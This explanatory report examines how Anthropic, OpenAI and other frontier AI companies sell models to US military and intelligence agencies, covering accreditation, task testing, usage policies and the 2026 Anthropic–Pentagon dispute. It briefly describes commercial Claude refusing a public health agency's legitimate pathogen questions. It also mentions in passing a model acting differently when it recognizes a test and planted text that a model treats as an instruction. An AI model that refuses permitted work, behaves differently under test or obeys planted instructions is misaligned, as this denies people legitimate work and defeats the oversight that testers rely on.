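# Frontier AI companies' national-security products and the use of safety research to sell them

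## What it takes to put a language model on a classified network

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024 and 2025, four American ones, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, began selling such models to the US military and intelligence agencies. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through the data company Palantir, and Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since that September, signed contracts with all four companies (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Some of the sellers have presented their AI safety research as a reason to trust their models with sensitive work. Critics doubt that the research justifies that trust, and the dispute intensified in 2026,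 when the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of its systems after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Claude.

An intelligence analyst who wants a language model to summarize 200 reports classified secret needs three approvals. Security officials must accredit the computing environment that will hold the reports. Her agency must test the model on this kind of task. The contract and the seller's usage policy must both permit the use. Different people give these approvals on different evidence, and having one does little to secure the others.

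### What the seller supplies

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text, first to continue a given text and then to follow instructions. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Such a model can summarize, translate and write code without separate training for each task. This versatility appeals to analysts, but it also means that nobody built the model specifically for their work.

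Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model try to do what its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. Much of it involves rewarding good answers during training. It also includes tests that tempt a model to deceive or cheat, and interpretability research, in which scientists examine a model's internal computations to learn why it gave a particular answer.

When a model refuses a request, it is usually because of its training. Commercial models generally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. For a weapons analyst, such refusals may be a defect, since some of her 200 reports may be about nerve agents. Companies also run classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests and answers in forbidden categories. A company can adjust or remove a classifier without retraining the model.

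A usage policy is the seller's written rules on what customers may do. It binds the customer, but the model may still refuse a task that the policy allows or carry out one that the policy forbids.

### Accrediting the environment

The US government classifies information at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW's coverage of the Pentagon's AI deals. Secret material stays on networks separate from the public internet. The military's main one is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. An analyst working on it cannot simply open a browser and paste a report into a commercial chatbot.

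The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security rules for cloud providers that want the Pentagon's business. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts cloud services into impact levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access to it. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 (IL6) is for information classified up to secret.

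Which tools the analyst can use depends on whether they have cleared level 5 or level 6. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026, and xAI's Grok has also joined. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT was added. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three have cleared level 5. The analyst can use the portal to fill in a travel form, but not to summarize her secret reports, because those require level 6.

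For IL6, DISA requires the provider to use infrastructure that serves only government customers and is separate from its other systems. DISA expects this infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. Users connect over SIPRNet or another approved circuit. Only companies under contract to a federal department or agency may offer such a service. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one example, Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct SIPRNet connection and a staff of cleared US citizens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has IL6 approval for its Secret Region.

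Approval takes two steps. An independent assessor checks the service against federal cybersecurity standards, and DISA, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization. An official at the military organization that wants the service must then weigh the risk to that organization's data and accept it in an "authority to operate". DISA authorizes individual services, not companies. An AI company that offers its model as a service inside another firm's accredited cloud inherits that cloud's compliance but still needs an authorization for its own application.

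All of this evidence concerns security. DISA grades weaknesses by whether they could lead to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and integrity here means that nobody has altered the data without authority. If the model invents a troop movement that appears in none of the 200 reports, the system stores the false sentence intact and delivers it promptly to a cleared reader, so no security control has failed. The analyst therefore learns nothing from accreditation about whether the model is honest or accurate.

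DISA's guide does not cover work above secret, for which the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services. Pentagon officials also speak of Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release of May 1, 2026, announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for both the secret level and Impact Level 7. But Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available, and that some of the companies were still settling details.

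So far the analyst's model has run in a cloud, where a distant data center does the computation and her terminal only sends and receives text. In edge deployment, the model runs on hardware at the place of use, such as a ship's server, a vehicle's computer or a laptop, so it keeps working when an enemy jams the link. But portable hardware has less memory and power, which usually means a smaller and less capable model, and updates have to wait until someone can connect the device.

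In a cloud, the provider's cleared staff can patch the model, run classifiers beside it and, if the contract allows, watch for misuse. Once a seller has handed over a model for a device in the field, it has few technical means to enforce its policy. The approval process also differs for government-owned services on government premises, including those at what DISA calls the tactical edge. They need an authority to operate, but not the provisional authorization used for commercial providers.

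### Testing the model for the task

In its 2024 memorandum, the White House treated approving AI systems and accrediting the networks that use them as separate steps, and told agencies to speed up both. It assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those tests would not show whether a model suited a particular national-security job, such as an analyst's. The agency considering the model for that job was responsible for testing that.

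An analyst who relies on a model's summaries needs to know how often they are wrong, and in what way. A useful test would have the model summarize reports whose contents experts already know, under working conditions, and count the warnings it dropped, the facts it invented and the claims it credited to the wrong source. Even small error rates matter when there are many reports. If a model summarizes 200 reports and has a 1 percent chance of misstating each one, independent of the others, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. At one error in a thousand, the chance of at least one misstatement is still about 18 percent. In practice, errors tend to cluster around hard or unusual documents, and some matter more than others. A missing "not" can do great harm, while a wrong date may do none.

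A model also needs to be tested for more than accuracy on ordinary reports. The risks the White House listed in 2024 include use outside the scope of a system's training, deliberate manipulation by foreign competitors, and "automation bias", operators' tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An adversary who expects a model to read a document can plant a sentence in it that the model will treat as an instruction, and testers will find that weakness only if they look for it.

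In mid-2026, the government was still asking for standard ways to test AI for national-security use. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit them.

### Permission to use it

The contents of the reports determine whether the contract and the usage policy permit the analyst's request. No seller is likely to object to summaries of reports on a foreign navy. If the 200 reports were profiles of Americans, a policy against mass domestic surveillance might forbid summarizing them, even with the same model on the same accredited network.

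A model can lose this permission after it enters service. Claude was already running on classified networks in early 2026 when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contractual limits on its use, not over any lapse in accreditation. The Pentagon described its May 2026 agreements with the other companies as covering "lawful operational use". Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of Claude's classified work to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

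### Security, reliability, obedience and limits

Sellers often call a model secure, trusted or safe, and officials use similar language. In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promised "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems". Such phrases cover at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

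Security against intruders, which is what accreditors examine, means that outsiders cannot read, steal, alter or disable the system or its data. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which people use it. NSPM-11 defines reliability similarly, and the White House separately defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A model that summarizes English reports well but machine-translated ones badly may be reliable for one desk but not for another.

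Obedience to the user means doing what the user asks. The nearest term in NSPM-11 is steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a given set of objectives, but the definition doesn't specify whose objectives. Obedience can make a model less reliable. If the analyst asks for evidence of an imminent attack, an overly obedient model may report finding it in 200 reports that contain none.

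Limits on use are deliberate restrictions that apply even when the user wants otherwise. The seller can write them into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or enforce them with classifiers. The seller considers a model reliable if it refuses the same forbidden request every time, while the user considers it broken. Much of the later quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about this difference.

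Alignment work mainly affects how reliable a model is, how well it obeys instructions, and what limits it keeps to. It does little to keep a spy out of a data center. When a company says its safety research makes its model fit for classified work, a buyer has to ask which property the research improved and whether anyone measured the improvement on a task like the buyer's own.

### What the government had asked for

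The memorandum President Biden issued on October 24, 2024, defined AI safety as the means of reducing harm from misuse, failures, accidents and unintended behavior, and separately defined AI security as protection against attack, theft and damage. It directed the Pentagon and other agencies to prioritize research on robustness, reliability and trustworthiness, including interpretability. It also ordered a working group on procurement to recommend rules that would, among other things, ensure "objective metrics" for safety, security and trustworthiness. Companies with large safety teams therefore had some reason to expect that safety might count in a bid.

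The Trump administration changed the vocabulary but kept the technical concern. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a passage on interpretability, control and robustness, which Insurance Journal (2025) quoted at length. According to the passage, engineers understand language models in outline but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes a system's behavior hard to predict, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Breaking Defense connected the passage to hallucination, the tendency of language models to output falsehoods unpredictably, which is the problem the analyst had with the invented troop movement.

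The plan proposed more research as the remedy, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the Commerce Department's AI center and the National Science Foundation. The resulting program is called AI Forge. In a June 2026 report, DARPA (2026) said the program complements commercial work and focuses on foundational research for national-security needs.

This passage is close to the best official support available to companies that use their safety research to sell products. The government named unpredictability as an obstacle to military use and research like theirs as a way to overcome it. However, the passage describes frontier systems in general and makes no exception for models from companies with strong interpretability teams. It supports funding the research, but it is only weak evidence that any model already on sale has benefited enough from it.

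President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum when he signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. The White House now requires that AI for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected such policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Sellers would then have to deliver systems that behave dependably while giving up much of their power to intervene after delivery.

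### Chronology

- October 24, 2024: President Biden issues the national security memorandum on AI.
- July 2025: The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awards contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- July 23, 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- March 3, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally finds that Claude poses a supply-chain risk, as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
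- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them, for AI on classified networks.
- June 5, 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces the 2024 memorandum.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, about a month after a district judge ruled for Anthropic in a separate case.

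## Anthropic: safety research as the reason to trust Claude with sensitive work

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has made safety research central to its public identity, and it relied on that identity when it began selling to the government. Between June 2024 and July 2025, it relaxed its rules for selected agencies, made its models available on classified networks, built a custom model and won a Pentagon contract. In February 2026, it rejected the Pentagon's terms, partly on the same grounds it had used to sell Claude.

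### Exceptions for selected agencies

In June 2024 Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and on Amazon's government cloud. Anthropic's general usage policy restricted much intelligence work, so the company wrote exceptions into its contracts with agencies it selected, allowing legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations.

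The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches the company's precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are. The tier is below the one for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic also noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, but Anthropic did not report the findings.

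In its public usage policy, Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy does not list which agencies have exceptions or what those exceptions allow. Anthropic also kept the power to decide where a government customer's limits lay, which the Pentagon contested in 2026.

### Onto the classified network with Palantir and Amazon

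In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services that brought Claude into an environment approved for secret data. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir, whose customers had mainly been government and defense agencies, supplied the hosting environment, which had Impact Level 6 accreditation, and its AI Platform, which officials use to connect a model to their data and build tools with it. Amazon supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, a service for running models. An analyst would therefore use Claude as one component of Palantir's software.

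Because of the partnership, Anthropic did not have to build its own accredited environment. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies already used to the government's complex contracting requirements had an advantage in this market, and that Amazon was a key investor in Anthropic.

Safety research played almost no part in the announcement. Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, spoke of "responsible AI solutions", and the companies promised that officials would keep their authority to make decisions. The only result they reported was that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on Claude and Palantir's platform to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. They gave no figure for how often the agents were wrong.

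Anthropic says its classified work began before the partnership. In a February 2026 statement, it described itself as the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and said it began supporting the military in June 2024.

### What Claude Gov changed

In 2025 Anthropic changed the model, having already adjusted its contracts. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced versions that only customers in classified environments can use. Agencies were already running them when Anthropic announced them in June. The Pentagon had used them through Anthropic's partners since March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national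 security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could operate in top secret environments.

Anthropic listed four improvements over its commercial models:

- Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material.
- It better understands documents from intelligence and defense work.
- It is more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security.
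- It interprets complex cybersecurity data better, for use in intelligence analysis.

The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why customers wanted fewer refusals. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, so a model trained to be cautious about such questions from unknown users is poorly suited to its work. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

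A model that refuses less can be more reliable for a national-security customer, so Anthropic had good reason to weaken Claude Gov's tendency to refuse. But that tendency was one of the behaviors that Anthropic's safety work had produced, and the company was advertising that work at the same time. Only tests of the altered model could establish whether the change had affected anything else.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. The announcement included no description of the tests and no results, such as error rates on intelligence documents or refusal rates before and after the model was changed. The word "same" also needs explaining, because a test that rewards a commercial model for refusing to discuss nerve agents would penalize a model built to discuss them with a cleared analyst. Anthropic must have changed the passing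 mark, changed the questions, or reduced refusals so narrowly that the tests did not detect it. Each would mean something different for a buyer, and Anthropic did not say which it was.

The district court's ruling describes Claude Gov's safeguards more fully than the announcement does. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring is much weaker. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or alter what the model does. The usage policy is purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. Training is therefore the only one of the three layers that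 can affect Claude's answer to a cleared analyst.

The policy had also become more permissive. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare had applied to the Pentagon throughout.

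### The sales argument

In July 2025 Anthropic announced its agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million. The announcement contained the company's argument for itself in compact form. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Government decisions affect millions of people and carry the highest stakes.
2. Stakes that high call for AI systems that are reliable, interpretable and steerable.
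3. Anthropic's research, testing and policies produce such systems.
4. Claude is therefore "uniquely suited" to sensitive national-security work.

Anthropic gave no argument for its claim that government work is high-stakes, and few buyers would ask for one. The work it mentioned included research on nuclear deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was extending access to Claude to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff. But stakes vary a great deal within government, where a mistake in a travel form is less serious than one that misleads a commander. A year earlier, the company had suggested that agencies use Claude to streamline document review and improve citizen services.

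**Qualities needed for high-stakes work.** Anthropic called reliability, interpretability and steerability "essential" without elaborating. Officials have broadly agreed about reliability and steerability, which the White House made requirements in NSPM-11 the following year.

Interpretability is not on the White House's list, and it is the hardest quality to prove necessary. A buyer does not need to look inside Claude to measure how often it invents facts. Interpretability matters more when tests cannot reproduce the conditions of use, such as a future war, or when a model might behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic could have made that case to the Pentagon, but did not do so in its announcement. It also did not specify who would steer Claude, which became the central question of the later dispute.

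The argument most needs evidence that Anthropic's systems have the three qualities. The company wrote that it was "building" systems to have them, which describes an aim. In support, it cited rigorous safety testing, collaborative work on governance, and strict usage policies.

Test results would have been the best evidence of Claude's reliability, but Anthropic included none. Work on governance may make a company more responsible, but it does not show whether Claude's summaries are accurate. A usage policy can raise the average quality of Claude's work by keeping customers away from tasks that Claude does badly, but it does not make Claude better at any task.

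A buyer who is asked to trust a supplier's policies also has to allow for the supplier changing them. In February 2026, the week of its final negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, the company dropped its core promise to stop training new models unless it could guarantee specific safety measures in advance. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said that stopping would not have helped anyone. The promise concerned Anthropic's own conduct and placed no limits on military customers.

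Better evidence came later from a district court ruling, which recorded that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. These tests are close to what an analyst's agency would need, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises them, which removes the seller's conflict of interest. The ruling contains no scores, so outsiders know that Claude passed but not by how much or on which tasks.

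The court also accepted Anthropic's statement that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". This is good evidence that Claude was useful, but weaker evidence for the sales argument, because customers might have been just as pleased with an equally capable model from a company that did little safety research. To credit the research, someone would have to test models that differ only in how much alignment work went into them on the same government tasks.

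Anthropic offered no comparison with other models to support its claim that Claude was "uniquely suited" to sensitive work. The Pentagon signed agreements with the same $200 million ceiling with Google, OpenAI and xAI that month. Anthropic's chief executive later listed several firsts, including the first frontier models on classified networks and the first custom models for national-security customers. These are real commercial achievements, but they show only that agencies were willing to use Claude before its rivals were available on those networks, not that Claude was safer. A buyer could still reasonably give some weight to that experience.

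When it announced the Pentagon contract, Anthropic listed its strict usage policies among the reasons that Claude suited sensitive work, a detail that matters more in light of what followed. It was therefore telling the Pentagon that it regarded limits on how the customer used Claude as part of the product.

### From selling point to refusal

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that the company's guardrails were "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three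 days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He praised the use of Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that the two banned uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon and should not be added now. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

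Amodei called the two restrictions "safeguards", which could mean contract terms or technical controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic used both, but the district court later found that only the contract limited the Pentagon's versions of Claude. The two sides were therefore arguing about what the Pentagon would promise, since Anthropic could not have stopped it from breaking that promise.

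#### Surveillance: a better model makes it worse

Amodei cited democratic values as the reason for the ban on mass domestic surveillance. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI can combine these scattered records, each of which may be harmless by itself, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. He argued that, to the extent such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

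This is why an "all lawful uses" clause could not satisfy him. He had made the same point in an email to Michael, objecting that US law permits domestic surveillance. Anthropic already had the restriction in 2025, when Gizmodo described it, and its restriction was broader than some competitors'. OpenAI, for example, restricted "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals, which might allow monitoring that the law authorizes.

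Amodei's objection to surveillance rests on democratic values, so it would apply even if Claude made no mistakes. A model that matched every record to the right person would produce more complete surveillance than an error-prone one, so progress in alignment and reliability would strengthen the objection. During the negotiations, Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that problem would not resolve Amodei's objection.

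Safety research therefore gives Anthropic limited authority here. The company knows a great deal about what its models can do with scattered data, and officials would be unwise to ignore it on that point. But an AI developer has no special expertise on whether a democracy should permit the practice, which is a political question. Amodei's concern is also limited to what a government may do to its own citizens. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so this restriction gives people elsewhere no comparable protection.

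#### Autonomous weapons: not reliable enough yet

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of the technology's present limits. He defined them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk.

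He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. His repeated references to "today" suggest that he considered this a temporary limitation. If he meant instead that no machine could ever exercise such judgment, better engineering would never lift the ban.

Amodei published no failure rate and described no test, though his emails to Michael had gone into more detail. In January he had told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The usage policy, as the district court quoted it, covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". An application may fit that description because Claude failed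 a test or because nobody trained or tested it for the job. Either reason is enough for a manufacturer to withhold its endorsement, just as a drug company need not prove that a medicine harms children before declining to recommend it for them. But only a failed test would show that Claude is unreliable at controlling a weapon.

Values also played some role. Anthropic argued that dropping the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. Michael claimed in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the red lines. The ruling does not settle which red line he meant. If it was the one on weapons, such an offer would be hard to reconcile with the technical argument, because a phone call would not make Claude more reliable. Anthropic has said that it never believed a private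 company should take part in operational decisions.

#### Can a seller have it both ways?

A Pentagon official who reread the July 2025 announcement might feel misled. Anthropic had recommended Claude for work in which "stakes couldn't be higher", on the ground that it was building reliable systems. Seven months later, its chief executive said those systems were too unreliable for a use with similarly high stakes. The official might argue that Anthropic has no technical reason to withhold Claude if it is reliable, and should not have advertised it that way if it is not.

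Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, made a related charge in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). She noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that covered "autonomous systems" for the military. The charge is weaker against Anthropic than it first appears, because not every autonomous system is an autonomous weapon. A drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link, for example, is only the former. Also, according to the district court, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude throughout.

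Anthropic's answer to the general objection is that whether a model is fit for use depends on the task. The same error rate can be tolerable in one job and disastrous in another, depending on who checks the work and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude misjudges one item in a hundred, whether the item is a report or a possible target. An analyst who checks each summary against its source and catches nine mistakes in ten will pass on one bad summary in a thousand. A fully autonomous weapon has nobody to catch its mistakes, and its strikes can't be undone. It would misjudge one target in a hundred, ten times the rate at which bad summaries get past the analyst.

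This answer is sound and shows that Amodei did not contradict himself, but it also weakens the sales argument. If fitness has to be established task by task, general safety research cannot make Claude suited to "sensitive national security applications" as a whole, and each application needs its own evidence. In the July announcement, Anthropic recommended Claude for the whole category and, apart from a reference to strict usage policies, mentioned no tasks for which it was unready. A more careful announcement would have listed the uses Anthropic had tested, the results, and the uses it advised against.

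The distinction also puts a heavy burden on the human who checks. In the illustration, an analyst who grows complacent and catches only half of Claude's mistakes lets through one bad summary in two hundred, five times as many as before. The same would be true of an officer approving targets a model proposed, which Amodei's definition of full autonomy does not cover. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

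His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. Anthropic considers Claude acceptable for target identification as long as a person makes the decision. But unlike the Pentagon, it cannot observe whether that person examines the model's suggestions or merely approves them. Its position therefore rests on assumptions about the military's conduct that the company cannot check.

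#### The offer of joint research

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work directly with the Pentagon on research to make its systems reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer matters to his argument because it presents the reason for the weapons ban as an engineering problem that might be solved. A company that wanted only to keep its technology out of such weapons would have had little reason to make the offer. Some people who admired Anthropic's refusal to let its systems power these weapons may not have noticed that it was also prepared to help build them.

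Joint work on reliability would have combined Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail with the Pentagon's knowledge of operations and its data for realistic tests. When Anthropic announced the July 2025 agreement, it described plans to exchange performance data and operational feedback, so the joint work would have extended something the two had already agreed to do.

Amodei did not specify how reliable a model would have to be, how anyone would measure its reliability, or who would decide that it was reliable enough. Without a threshold, the Pentagon could have spent years on the research and Anthropic could still have refused. An agreed test and passing score could have turned the dispute over weapons into one over evidence, which safety researchers are well placed to help resolve. A test would not have resolved the dispute over surveillance, because Amodei would have objected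 whatever the result.

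## OpenAI: safeguards that the company runs itself

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it would enforce its limits itself, with software and staff under its control, whereas Anthropic could only ask the Pentagon to promise to respect similar limits. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. Just over two years earlier, OpenAI's rules had still banned military use of its models.

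### From a ban on military use to a Pentagon contract

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewrite of the policy had dropped the words "military and warfare". The new version told users not to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer document. A spokesperson later added that the company hoped to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the new wording made it possible to discuss such work.

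Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that OpenAI's emphasis had moved from a plain prohibition to flexibility and compliance with the law. She thought the change mattered for safety because much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of artificial intelligence, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone still allowed support for the command systems around them. Both observations apply equally to the terms OpenAI accepted two years later.

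OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to national security on October 24, the day President Biden issued his memorandum on AI. The company's four guiding values were safety, democratic values, responsibility and accountability, and it described the goal of safety as protecting people from harm. Two internal teams would review each proposed use. OpenAI suggested logistics, translation, summarization and the study of civilian harm as suitable uses. It treated safety mainly as a matter of choosing the right tasks, and did not claim that its research had made the models dependable enough for them.

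Six weeks later, OpenAI and the defense company Anduril agreed to work on systems that protect American and allied forces from drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), they planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, so that the systems could "detect, assess and respond" to possibly lethal attacks in real time. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), a copy of the press release, adds that the models would work with Lattice, Anduril's software platform. The companies promised to deploy AI "responsibly", and Anduril's chief executive spoke of faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. OpenAI's policy still forbade using its models to develop weapons. A system that responds to an armed drone may have to shoot it down, so the partnership complied with that policy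 only if "weapons" was read fairly narrowly or if the model's part stopped short of firing.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) described safety in terms closer to the security and privacy rules that accreditors check. Agencies could host this version of ChatGPT in their own Microsoft cloud, which helped them meet those rules, including the ones for Impact Level 5. OpenAI's usage policies still applied, but the customer hosted the product. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI presented its own continuing control as the main safeguard.

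OpenAI (2025) grouped this work under the name OpenAI for Government on June 16 and offered custom national-security models to a limited number of customers. It also announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its examples, mostly administrative, were health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that the Pentagon described the award as also covering frontline warfighting. OpenAI promised "safe" and "secure" tools and required every use to comply with its policies.

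At a conference that month, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security work, said that developing AI safely and responsibly meant the company had to work with government (The Washington Times, 2025). By that reasoning, selling to the Pentagon is part of being safe, which suits OpenAI's commercial interests. The argument has some merit, since officials who never use these models will struggle to govern them, but a buyer cannot learn from it how well the models work.

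### The agreement of February 2026

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal, names three red lines:

- no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance
- no use of it to direct autonomous weapons systems
- no use of it for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system

Anthropic had set similar limits on surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon had just excluded it. OpenAI nevertheless claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

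OpenAI also said that it had come to classified work later than Anthropic because it had not felt that its "safeguards and systems were ready", and that it had been working to change that. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave up business for safety. However, the company did not describe what had been missing or what test the safeguards had since passed. It may also have had a commercial motive, because the Pentagon suddenly needed a replacement for Claude. Chief executive Sam Altman later conceded that the initial agreement had been "opportunistic and sloppy", as EFF, a digital-rights group, noted.

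#### A model that stays in the cloud

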